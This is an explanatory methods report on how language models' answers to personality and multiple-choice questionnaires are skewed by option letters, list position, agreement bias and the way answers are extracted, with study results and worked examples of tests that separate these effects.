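If developers train later models on such questions, the skewed answer keys could give those models a position or letter preference, much as skewed lists did in Wu and colleagues' small networks. This effect on later models is conjecture, because Tang and colleagues measured how models write questions, not how training on them affects a model.

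### Do models copy people?

People have response biases too. Besides acquiescence, they tend to favour options near the top of a list in written surveys. Language models might have learned these habits from human text.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested this with seven models from the Llama 2 family and two versions of GPT-3.5. They built 2,578 pairs of questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. In some pairs, the second version had a change known to shift people's answers, such as a reversed list of options or a leading question. In others, it had typing errors or scrambled letters, which have little effect on people's answers. They drew 50 answers to every question from each model.

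In the test for acquiescence, the original question asks whether the United States is more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The altered version begins "Wouldn't you agree" and offers yes or no. Option A stands for "more united" in both versions, so a constant preference for A or for the first line cancels out, leaving the effect of the leading wording.

No model matched the human pattern on all five biases in the study. The largest Llama 2 base model came closest, shifting significantly in the human direction on four of them. On the fifth, which contrasts "allow" with "forbid", it shifted 42 points in the opposite direction. Typing errors or scrambled letters significantly changed the answers of all nine models. People tend to be harder to sway when they are sure of their opinion, but seven of the nine models showed no such relationship.

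These results count against imitation as a general explanation. If models had copied their biases from people, their biases should mostly run in the same direction as people's, and misspelled words should have little effect. But Tjuatja and colleagues took the human pattern from earlier research rather than giving people the same altered questions. The models they tested are also three years old, and they used opinion surveys, not personality tests. Imitation might still explain part of what the largest base model did.

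### Differences that none of this explains

The results for the Llama 2 family are also hard to reconcile with the other explanations. The table gives the average change in percentage points, counting human-like changes as positive. Solar is another company's instruction-tuned version of the 70B base model. The chat models had both instruction tuning and RLHF.

| Model | Reversing the options | Leading question |
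|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.9 | 1.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.8 | −11.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | −9.8 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Llama 2 13B chat | −9.3 | 1.9 (not significant) |
| Llama 2 70B chat | −0.5 (not significant) | 11.1 |
| Solar | −9.7 | 18.5 |

It is unclear from the formula that Tjuatja and colleagues print for the order effect whether a positive number means a preference for the top of the list. The figures in the first column are therefore better evidence that the models differ than of which end each one favours.

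The three base models have nearly the same design and were trained on the same text, yet their order effects range from 5 to 46 points. Depth does not explain this range in any simple way, because the 70B model has the most layers and the smallest effect. In the smaller models, further training coincides with a change in the effect's sign. The reward model may not be the cause, because Solar, which had instruction tuning without RLHF, also changed sign relative to its base model.

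Token frequency and the causal mask also don't explain why two models from the same family would prefer different letters. In Song and colleagues' test, OPT-13B favoured (A) and OPT-30B favoured (D), although both were trained on the same text. Each model had its own prompt, so a difference in wording may have contributed. Tang and colleagues did find similar preferences within model families, so the preferences are not pure chance, but their models were writing questions rather than answering them.

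The tendency to agree also varies across models. The leading question made the 13B base model less likely to choose the suggested answer and the 70B model more likely to choose it. On personality tests, some models prefer one end of the scale and others prefer the other. Weak binding does not help explain these differences, because it does not by itself push answers in a particular direction.

Some of these differences may be due to chance in training, such as the random starting weights or the order of the training text. Researchers could measure how much of a letter preference is due to chance by training several copies of one model that differ only in those respects and giving each the same questionnaire.

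## Choosing how the model's answer is read

The measured strength of a label or position preference depends partly on which output the researcher counts as the answer. Given the item about feeling comfortable around people, a model might assign "A" a higher probability than the other four letters but write "Sure! I would choose (B)". A researcher who compares the letters' probabilities would record "very accurate", while one who reads the written reply would record "moderately accurate".

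Researchers get an answer in four main ways.

| Reading | What the researcher records | What it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| First-token reading | The most probable option label | Label and position preferences; replies that open with some other word |
| Full-text scoring | The option whose wording has the highest average log probability | A preference for common or predictable wording |
| Written answer, free or restricted to valid options | The option named in the reply | Label and position preferences, often weaker; refusals if free, forced choices if restricted |
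| Open response, classified afterwards | The option or stance that a classifier assigns to the text | Classifier errors; effects of the writing task |

First-token reading and full-text scoring both need token probabilities, which companies often do not provide. According to *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, but nothing comparable was available for Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Researchers testing models like these can use only the written text.

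### When the first token and the reply disagree

First-token reading suits base models, which often don't write a usable reply. An instruction-tuned model may start its reply with a word instead of an answer letter. If it is 97% likely to begin with "Sure", the five letters share at most 3% of the probability, and the recorded answer depends on how the model ranks five improbable tokens. The first token can also be a letter that isn't the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which first-token reading records as A.

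*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the two readings disagree. The study gave six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 Pew survey questions about public issues, ten times each with the options shuffled. A trained classifier identified the option chosen in each reply. The disagreement rate was as high as 66.2% for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and fell to 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused part of the disagreement, since the smallest model refused about half the questions, but a considerable share had other causes.

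Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the disagreement for five of the six but did not remove it. Showing them an example of the format increased it for most. One prompt included a dummy question with the answer "C". With that prompt, the first-token answer of the largest Llama 2 model was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only asked for a letter first. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the labels. Adding an example to get tidier answers can therefore create a label preference.

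In a second study, *Look at the Text* (2024), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested which reading is more stable. They gave four models exam questions in 57 subjects and changed the questions in five ways: adding typing errors, swapping letters, swapping words, shuffling the option texts while keeping the option letters in place, and adding three extra options such as "I don't know". They measured stability as entropy, which is 0 if a model always picks the same text, 0.81 if it picks another text one time in four, and 1 if it picks two texts equally often.

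| Model | First token and reply disagree | Entropy of first-token answer, options shuffled | Entropy of written answer, options shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Written answers were clearly more stable than first-token answers in the three models where the two often disagreed. In Llama 2 7B and Gemma, written answers also had less selection bias than first-token answers corrected with a method from Zheng and colleagues. Shuffling the options changed both kinds of answer more than typing errors or swapped words did.

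Some of this stability may come from refusals. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in the moral scenarios category, so its selection bias there was zero. The written answers were still far from stable, with entropies of 0.52 to 0.68 on questions that have a correct answer.

These results are for models from 2023 and early 2024. The closest thing to a replication on newer models is *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), which tested how ten open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families predicted the answers of people with a given background to political surveys. The researchers presented the options with and without letters, in original and reversed order, and measured agreement across the four layouts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 with ordinary first-token reading,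 0.53 when only tokens from valid options could count, 0.74 for written answers restricted to valid options, and 0.76 for open responses that the model itself then classified.

Written answers therefore still seem to have an advantage in models newer than Llama 2, at least in the larger ones. In models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, no form of written answer scored above 0.20. Predicting a voter's answer is also a different task from self-description, and Ahnert and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to tests of the model itself. They did not test any of the large commercial systems.

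A written answer also needs a rule for extracting the choice. In *My Answer is C*, simple string matching agreed with human annotators on only 55% of replies, while the trained classifier agreed on 99%. The problem is greater with models that reason in writing before they reply. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) reports that changing the extraction rule changes the distribution of recorded answers. It describes one rule that took the answer from the model's reasoning instead of its final reply.

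### Scoring the wording instead of the letter

Full-text scoring, which Song and colleagues used for their unlettered format, usually adjusts for an option's length by averaging the log probabilities of its tokens:

score = (1/*n*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ), where *n* is the number of tokens in the option and each *p* is the probability of a token given everything before it.

Suppose that the two tokens of "very accurate" have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40, and the four tokens of "neither accurate nor inaccurate" have 0.10, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.90. Without length normalisation, the scores are the products, 0.12 and 0.068, so "very accurate" wins. With it, the logs are averaged and converted back, which gives 0.35 and 0.51, so "neither accurate nor inaccurate" wins. The model was unlikely to begin with "neither", but the rest of the phrase is easy to predict from that word, and those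 later tokens raise the average. Length normalisation replaces a bias against long options with a bias towards predictable phrases.

A model can also give an option a low probability because its wording is uncommon. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which GPT-3 had to choose the most populous country in North America. It chose "USA" over "Canada", but gave "Canada" the higher probability when the list had "U.S. of A." instead of "USA". The model's probability for the right country was divided among several names, and "U.S. of A." is a rare one. On a Likert scale, "moderately accurate" could lose probability to "mostly true" or "somewhat accurate" in the same way.

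Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". Song and colleagues' blank-statement correction divides in a similar way. With the largest GPT-3 model, Holtzman and colleagues' method raised accuracy on a set of science questions to 58.0%, from 33.2% with raw probabilities and 43.8% with averaging. But on a task of choosing how a passage continues, it reached only 53.5%, compared with 77.2% for averaging. Researchers can choose a scoring rule for an exam by comparing accuracy in this way, but they can't do so for a self-assessment test, because it has no correct answers.

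Competition from unlisted wordings matters less when the prompt lists the options, as a self-assessment test normally does. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, proved that it cannot change the answer if

probability outside the listed options < probability of the top option − probability of the runner-up.

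When instruction-tuned models saw the options and two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of answers. The same inequality can also be used to check first-token reading. The invented model from the start of this report gave "A" a probability of 0.34, "B" 0.31 and everything outside the five letters 0.10. The gap between "A" and "B" is only 0.03, so B could have been the top answer if the model had put that 0.10 on other ways of writing it, such as "b" or "Moderately".

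A model that passes this check may still be biased toward one listed phrase over another. Song and colleagues' base models gave their constant "very accurate" answers in a format that listed every option without letters.

### What forcing a choice does

Free written answers include refusals and hedges, which a Likert scale cannot score, so many researchers instruct the model to pick an option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues examined this practice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They used the Political Compass Test, which asks whether the respondent agrees or disagrees with 62 propositions and has no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they found had used prompts meant to force a choice.

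Without such a prompt, none of the ten models tested gave a valid answer to every proposition. Mistral 7B v0.1 did best, with valid answers to 75.8%, while four models gave none. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 emphasised that the model could not have an opinion and 63 gave arguments for both sides, but only 6 were outright refusals. Most of these replies therefore responded to the proposition, but in a way that did not fit the scale.

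The effect of forcing an answer depended on the prompt's wording and the model. Under every forcing prompt, GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to at least 80.6% of the propositions, while GPT-4 gave valid answers to almost none. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction to pick an option but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job.

Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral for open responses, such as a blog post about the proposition, and had GPT-4 classify each as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. They used ten phrasings in each format and compared the majority answers. GPT-3.5 switched from agreeing in the multiple-choice format to disagreeing in the open one on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition.

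This one-sidedness suggests that something other than political opinion changed. Acquiescence in the multiple-choice format would produce it. So would a preference for later options, because the list ran from "strongly disagree" to agreement. The models might also tend to disagree when they write opinion pieces. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but each could shift a political score. Most of GPT-3.5's changes on the social scale moved it from "authoritarian" towards "libertarian". A general shift towards disagreement would have this effect if most of the affected propositions had an authoritarian slant.

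Open responses are closer to how people use these models, but they do not directly reveal a model's real opinion. The prompts still required a clear stance, and a blog post may express the view of an imagined blogger. In open responses, changing the phrasing produced contradictory stances on 13 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral, compared with 23 and 14 in the multiple-choice format.

### A space after the colon

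Details that a researcher might not record can affect whether a model gives a valid answer. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 17 models whether they agreed, yes or no, with 693 statements from 39 psychological questionnaires, and read only the first token of each answer. When they put a space instead of a line break after the prompt's final colon, the share of valid answers from Falcon-7B fell from 100% to zero. The Llama 2 13B base model also fell to zero, but its chat version still gave valid answers every time.

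A valid answer could still change with the formatting. GPT-4, the most capable model in the study, changed 5% to 12% of its answers when the researchers altered the spacing, the separators or the last line of the prompt. These edits don't affect the prompt's meaning, so the share of answers they change is a rough baseline for judging an order check. If 8% of a model's answers change when the options are reordered, and 7% change when a double space replaces a line break, the order may have little effect of its own.

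In Shu and colleagues' study, most models gave the same answer more than 70% of the time when "Yes or No" became "No or Yes", but a model that always answered "yes" would also pass that check. The researchers also reversed the meaning of the statements, which is a harder test because the answer should then reverse too. Ten of the 15 models in this part of the study did about as well as random answering, or worse. Only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Flan-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned model from Google, reached the researchers' threshold of 60% on all the consistency checks. Adding a personality description to the prompt lowered average consistency under negation.

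### Test the output that will be scored

A researcher should check for bias on the same output that will supply the scores, using the same prompt, formatting and extraction rule. A first-token check is weak evidence of bias in written answers when the first token and the written answer differ half the time. It could lead a researcher to reject usable replies or trust untested ones.

The written answer is the natural choice for a claim about how a model presents itself to users. Ahnert and colleagues recommend restricting it to valid options, which gave stable results with little computation in their larger models. But the restriction hides refusals, so the researcher should also run the items without it and count how often the model declines, hedges or gives no usable answer. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to language models, makes readings easier to compare by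 supporting token probabilities, restricted answers and classified open responses.

Leaving out invalid answers can change a trait score. For example, if a trait has 30 forward-keyed and 30 reverse-keyed items, a model that answers "moderately accurate" to all of them scores 3.00. If it refuses 20 of the reverse-keyed items, perhaps because they sound unflattering, the remaining items average (30 × 4 + 10 × 2)/40 = 3.50. Counting each refusal as a neutral 3 gives 3.33. Researchers should therefore report refusals and other invalid answers separately for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and state how they handled them in scoring.

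## Testing whether the label or the position decides the answer

To separate label preference from position preference, a researcher has to move the letters and the answer texts independently. Reversing the answers while (A) stays on the first line can't separate them. Five changes to the prompt build up to this, starting with the one that takes the least effort. The rest of the prompt and the rule for reading the answer should stay the same throughout.

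### Five changes to the prompt

One test is to leave the statement blank. If the model still answers "very accurate", the format produced that answer. "Neither" is harder to interpret, because it is a sensible reply when there is nothing to rate. If (A) is also the first line and the agreeing end of the scale, the blank prompt cannot show which of the three causes a preference. A model may also treat the missing statement as a mistake and answer differently than it would on a real item. Random words can replace the statement instead. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, wrote 1,000 four-option questions out of random words and picked the "correct" answers at random, so an unbiased model should score about 25%.

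One test is to reverse the order of the option texts while leaving the letters in place. If the model picks the same letter again, either the letter or the line influenced its answer, and if it picks the same text, neither did. The exception is the middle option, which doesn't move, so a model that always picks (C) passes. On numbered scales, the numbers can stay in place while their meanings change. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues did this as a precaution when they gave eleven models rating tasks in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026).

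**Rotating the options** means moving each text down one line and the last text to the top, and repeating this until every text has been on every line. Five options need five versions, compared with 120 for all possible orders. Rotation exposes a model that always picks (C), but it can't show whether the model is following the letter or the line. It also breaks the order of the scale, since a rotated list may jump from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate" halfway down, and some answers may change because of this odd order.

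**Shuffle the letters while the texts stay where they are.** The list might then look like this:

```
(C) Very accurate
(E) Moderately accurate
(A) Neither
(B) Moderately inaccurate
(D) Very inaccurate
```

A model that prefers the letter A now answers "neither", while a model that prefers the first line still answers "very accurate". This change separates label preference from position preference. But lists with jumbled letters are rare, so they may weaken symbol binding and cause errors unrelated to either preference.

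One test is to replace or remove the labels. If a preference disappears when numbers replace letters, it depended on the letters. But new labels can bring new preferences. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) relabelled option B as "I", a very common word, and small models that had favoured "A" favoured "I" instead.

If the options have no labels, any remaining preference for a position in the list cannot come from a letter. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) includes a prompt that can be used for this test. It lists the options without letters and tells the model to reply with one of the exact phrases. Nowak and colleagues put an identical dash before each option to keep the look of a list. Without letters, the researcher reads the answer from the phrase instead, so a preference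 for a common phrase can affect the result.

Ada always picks the letter A, Finn always picks the first line, and Yara always agrees. Here is how they would respond to each change.

| Change | Ada | Finn | Yara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank statement | (A) Very accurate | (A) Very accurate | (A) Very accurate |
| Options reversed | (A) Very inaccurate | (A) Very inaccurate | (E) Very accurate |
| Options rotated | (A), with a new text each time | (A), with a new text each time | "Very accurate", with a new letter each time |
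| Letters shuffled as above | (A) Neither | (C) Very accurate | (C) Very accurate |
| Letters removed | No A to choose | Very accurate | Very accurate |

Shuffling the letters separates Ada from Finn but not Finn from Yara, because "very accurate" is still on the first line. A researcher can separate all three by rotating the texts down one line and the letters down two for each new prompt. Over five prompts, each text appears once on every line and once with every letter, and each letter appears once on every line. Ada's five answers then share a letter but have five different lines and texts. Finn's share only the line, and Yara's share only the text. This takes 1,500 prompts for a 300-item inventory.

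### Three measures

The simplest measure is the share of items whose answer changes on reversal:

share changed = items with a different answer text / all items.

| Statement | Original list | Reversed list | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel comfortable around people | (A) Very accurate | (E) Very accurate | no |
| Make friends easily | (B) Moderately accurate | (B) Moderately inaccurate | yes |
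| Prefer to be alone | (B) Moderately accurate | (B) Moderately inaccurate | yes |
| Let things proceed at their own pace | (C) Neither | (C) Neither | no |

In this invented example, two of the four answers change, so the share is 50%. The extraversion score is 3.5 both times because the two changes cancel out.

The share of answers that change needs a baseline. One option is the share that change after a harmless formatting edit. If the researcher samples the replies at random, another is the share that change when the same prompt runs twice.

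*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options on 1,037 law school admission questions. This changed the outcome on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for frontier models and on 25% to 30% for small ones. The small models gained about as many correct answers as they lost, which the paper attributes to random variation rather than position. But a model that favours (A) would also gain and lose about equally when shuffling puts the correct answers on random lines. Counting how often the model picks each letter, which the paper also did, is a better check.

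A-bias is a count of this kind. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues defined it for a question with *k* options as

A-bias = (share of "A" answers over all orders of the options) − 1/*k*.

Three options have only six possible orders, so a small table can show them all.

| Text at A | Text at B | Text at C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Neither | Inaccurate | A, "accurate" |
| Accurate | Inaccurate | Neither | A, "accurate" |
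| Neither | Accurate | Inaccurate | B, "accurate" |
| Neither | Inaccurate | Accurate | A, "neither" |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | Neither | B, "accurate" |
| Inaccurate | Neither | Accurate | A, "inaccurate" |

This invented model chose A four times out of six, so its A-bias is 4/6 − 1/3, or 0.33. A model that always chose "accurate" would pick A twice and have an A-bias of zero. Always picking A gives 0.67, and never picking it gives −0.33. The measure can miss a preference for another letter, so researchers should calculate it for every label. It also can't separate a preference for the label A from a preference for the first position when A always comes first, as it does here.

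The spread of recall needs questions with a correct answer. A label's recall is the percentage of questions the model gets right among those whose correct answer has that label. The spread is the standard deviation of these percentages. Suppose an exam has 100 correct answers at each of four letters, and a model gets 90 right at A, 70 at B, 60 at C and 60 at D. The mean is 70, so

spread = √((20² + 0² + 10² + 10²)/4) = 12.2 percentage points.

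Recall works better than counting letters when the answer key is uneven. If half of all correct answers are at B, a perfect model picks B half the time, but its recall is 100% for every letter, so the spread is zero.

### Why the evidence points to the letter

Zheng and colleagues measured recall in 20 models, including the LLaMA, Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon families and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The benchmarks were MMLU (57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and CommonsenseQA. In one experiment, they moved every correct MMLU answer to the same letter. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

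| Model | Original key | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

When every correct answer was at A, llama-30B scored higher than gpt-3.5-turbo, although it was 14 points behind on the original answer key. The models were also biased toward different options, so a single fixed answer key can change their ranking.

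This experiment changed an answer's letter and its position together. To separate their effects, Zheng and colleagues changed the labels. These are the results for gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU.

| Format | Spread of recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A/B/C/D | 5.5 | 67.2% |
| a/b/c/d | 6.8 | 67.0% |
| 1/2/3/4 | 3.8 | 65.8% |
| (A)/(B)/(C)/(D) | 8.1 | 66.5% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7% |

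Shuffling hardly changed the spread in gpt-3.5-turbo's recall by letter, so the imbalance evidently went with the letters. If the model had preferred certain lines, shuffling would have distributed that preference over all four letters and evened out the recall. The imbalance almost disappeared when the letters were removed, leaving a spread of 1.0 point. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and at this level of accuracy chance alone would produce a spread of a little under 1 point, which leaves little room for a position preference.

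Either result alone would be weaker evidence. Shuffling made the prompt less natural and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Without the letters, gpt-3.5-turbo had to write out the whole option, and the open models were scored on the full text of each option instead of the first token, so some of the improvement could come from the change in how answers were read. Shuffling avoids this problem because the model still answered with a letter.

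Removing the letters lowered the spread on MMLU by 6.4 points on average, but not in every model. The spread fell only from 8.5 to 7.0 for llama-30B, and it rose from 7.5 to 9.6 for llama-2-13B and from 4.1 to 4.9 for llama-2-70B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that label and position preferences had partly cancelled each other out in these models. They conclude that label preference is the main cause of selection bias and that position preference is less regular, varying with the model and the task. This conclusion fits their data, but a researcher cannot use it to predict how a particular model will behave.

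### Personality items with ChatGPT and Llama 2

*Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* tested ChatGPT and the 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2 on a 300-item Big Five inventory. The study used three prompts from earlier work: one with lettered options, one with numbered options running from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and one that asked only for a number from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). It ran each prompt with its scale in both directions, with almost no randomness in the replies.

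ChatGPT's extraversion score was 4.57 with the lettered prompt, 3.22 with the numbered one and 2.47 with the bare scale. These prompts differ in several ways, including whether the statement comes before or after the options, so the differences in score don't measure label preference.

The researchers used the Mann-Whitney U test to compare two sets of 60 item scores for a trait. The test ranks all the scores together and checks whether one set tends to rank higher. They made 30 comparisons for each model, 15 between prompts and 15 between orders. The differences were significant at the 5% level in 29 comparisons for ChatGPT, 24 for Llama 2 7B, 26 for 13B and 19 for 70B. If order and prompt made no difference, about 1.5 of the 30 would be significant by chance.

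That is strong evidence that the scores depend on the format, but it is less clear how much of the evidence concerns order. One passage of the paper describes comparing each prompt with its own reversed version, while another lists comparisons between the different reversed prompts, which would test wording again. The Mann-Whitney test also treats the two sets as independent, although they contain the same items. If half the answers moved from 2 to 4 and the other half from 4 to 2, the test would show no difference.

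ChatGPT's answers may have more than one cause. When the lettered list was reversed, its published means on all five traits were between 3.93 and 4.05, with standard deviations of at most 0.40, so nearly every item scored 4. The researchers probably did not reverse the scores of reverse-keyed items, in which case ChatGPT answered "moderately accurate" almost throughout. It had also mostly agreed when the list was in its original order. A fixed preference for one letter or line would have moved its answers to the disagreeing side, so a preference for the agreeing end of the scale is a better explanation.

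Llama 2 13B's results are different with the numbered prompt. Its mean scores in the two directions add up to within 0.1 of 6 on every trait, for example 2.11 and 3.81 for openness. This would happen if the model wrote the same numbers regardless of which end meant agreement, or if it expressed the same level of agreement both times and the analysis failed to convert one of the two scales. The raw replies could show which explanation is right, but the means cannot, which is a good reason to publish counts by label, line and text alongside trait scores.

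### Newer models and reasoning first

The most recent broad study, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, dates from October 2026. The researchers tested eight models on MMLU, including Qwen3-1.7B, the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2. They moved all the correct answers to A, then to B, C and D in turn, and measured the gap between each model's highest and lowest accuracy. The letters stayed in order, so the correct answer's label and position always changed together.

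The models answered either directly or after the instruction "Let's think step by step", and with or without five solved example questions. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Direct | Direct, with examples | Reasoning first | Reasoning first, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
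| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model was more biased than the rest, which fits the researchers' conclusion that larger models are less biased, but bias did not fall steadily with size among the others. When answering directly, Qwen3-235B had nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B.

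Example questions reduced the gap for five models and increased it for three, with the largest increase for Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers note that the correct answers in the examples may fall on some letters more often than others, which could add another bias.

Having the models reason before answering had the most consistent effect. Without examples, it reduced the gap for six of the eight models, and for five of them by more than half. GPT-5.2's gap did not change, and DeepSeek-V3.2's grew. With examples, it helped every model except GPT-5.2. The accuracy of the two DeepSeek models barely depended on position in their "thinking" modes, in which they reason at length before answering.

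In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had found that reasoning first helped much less. The spread of recall for gpt-3.5-turbo fell only from 5.5 to 4.5 on MMLU and rose from 3.3 to 3.4 on ARC-Challenge. Telling the model that the options were in random order did not help. The reduction on MMLU was about a fifth, compared with more than half for most of the newer models, though the two studies use different measures. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, which may explain the difference, but the prompts also differed, because Zheng and colleagues asked for the letter in a separate request after the reasoning.

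*GYROval* still lists reasoning before answering among the remedies that fail to eliminate option bias. This is consistent with the October study, where most gaps shrank but few reached zero. The gaps could also be much larger in languages other than English. When the models reasoned first, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. A translated questionnaire therefore needs to be checked separately for option bias.

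### Where no answer is correct

These exam results may not apply to self-description, though there is some reason to think that the direction of a preference carries over. Zheng and colleagues found that the letters a model favoured were moderately similar across subjects, and llama-30B leaned towards A and B on all the benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used census questions that have no correct answer for a model, such as a person's sex, and randomised the letter and line of each answer independently. On most questions, the base models they tested had significant preferences for both particular letters and particular lines, and the letter preference tended to be stronger.

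The size of a preference is less likely to carry over, because a high exam score can hide it. Suppose a model knows 90% of the answers and picks A on the rest. It scores 100% when every correct answer is at A and 90% when none are, a gap of only 10 points, even though the letter determines its answer to every question it does not know. Similarly, a gap of 3.6 points could mean a slight preference on many questions or a complete preference on 3.6% of them. Many self-assessment items may be like the questions the model does not know.

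Zheng and colleagues found evidence that selection bias most affects answers the model is unsure of. When they applied PriDe, their correction for this bias, it mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence.

The random-word questions of Nowak and colleagues are the extreme case, because nothing in them favours any answer. The researchers tested 13 open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and put five solved examples before each question. They put the correct answer in the same position in the examples and the question, so a model could score well by copying the pattern. With lettered options, every model averaged at least 40%, and some had median scores above 95%. When the researchers replaced the letters with dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, several models fell to nearly 25%.

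The results also show that reasoning before answering has limits. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, referred explicitly to the example answers as it worked out its own. On an exam, reasoning can lead a model to the correct text, so the letter has less influence on its choice. When a question has no correct answer, the model may instead reason from the pattern in the example answers. A self-assessment test without examples contains such a pattern only if the model's earlier answers remain in its context.

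Exam questions also cannot show whether a model prefers one end of a scale, because their options do not form a scale that repeats from one question to the next. For these reasons, a model with a low bias score on MMLU still needs to be tested with the five changes to the questionnaire itself.

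## Separating a trait from a preference for one end of the scale

A respondent who always agrees passes every test that only reorders or relabels the options. Reverse-keyed items reveal this bias, because the respondent agrees both that they make friends easily and that they prefer to be alone. These items also let a researcher estimate how strongly a respondent prefers one end of the scale.

### Splitting the answers into two parts

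Meyer and colleagues describe each answer as a sum:

answer = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + noise

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale), and *θ* is the respondent's trait level on the same scale. The key *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias *b* is how far the respondent leans towards agreement on every item, and negative values mean a lean towards disagreement. Noise covers anything specific to a single item.

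Averaging over many items makes most of the noise cancel. Call the mean raw answer *F* for the forward-keyed items and *R* for the reverse-keyed ones, where "raw" means before the scorer reverses anything. Then

*F* = *θ* + *b* and *R* = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*.

The bias raises both means, while the trait raises one and lowers the other. Subtracting the two equations removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

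*θ* = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2 and *b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*.

Suppose a model's means are 4.2 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 3 + 0.6/2 = 3.3, and its bias is 7.8/2 − 3 = 0.9. The model is at most slightly extraverted, but its ratings on both sets of items are 0.9 points higher than its trait level would explain.

The ordinary trait score mixes the two. If a share *p* of the items is forward-keyed, the equations give

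score = *θ* + (2*p* − 1)*b*.

With half the items reverse-keyed, the bias cancels out and the score is 3.3. The forward-keyed items alone would give 4.2, and the reverse-keyed items alone would give 6 − 3.6 = 2.4, so the same model could be scored as an extravert or an introvert, depending on which items the test used. A model that repeats one answer *x* is the extreme case, with a trait level of *θ* = 3 and a bias of *b* = *x* − 3.

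If each group has 30 items and the raw answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.13. A trait estimate of 3.3 is then only a little over two standard errors from the midpoint.

The method also assumes that the two groups of items are equally easy to agree with. If the reverse-keyed statements are milder than the forward-keyed ones, an honest respondent may agree with both kinds and appear biased. Human data on the same items help detect this problem, because such a mismatch should shift people's bias estimates away from zero too. On the personality inventory that Meyer and colleagues used, people's estimates cluster around zero.

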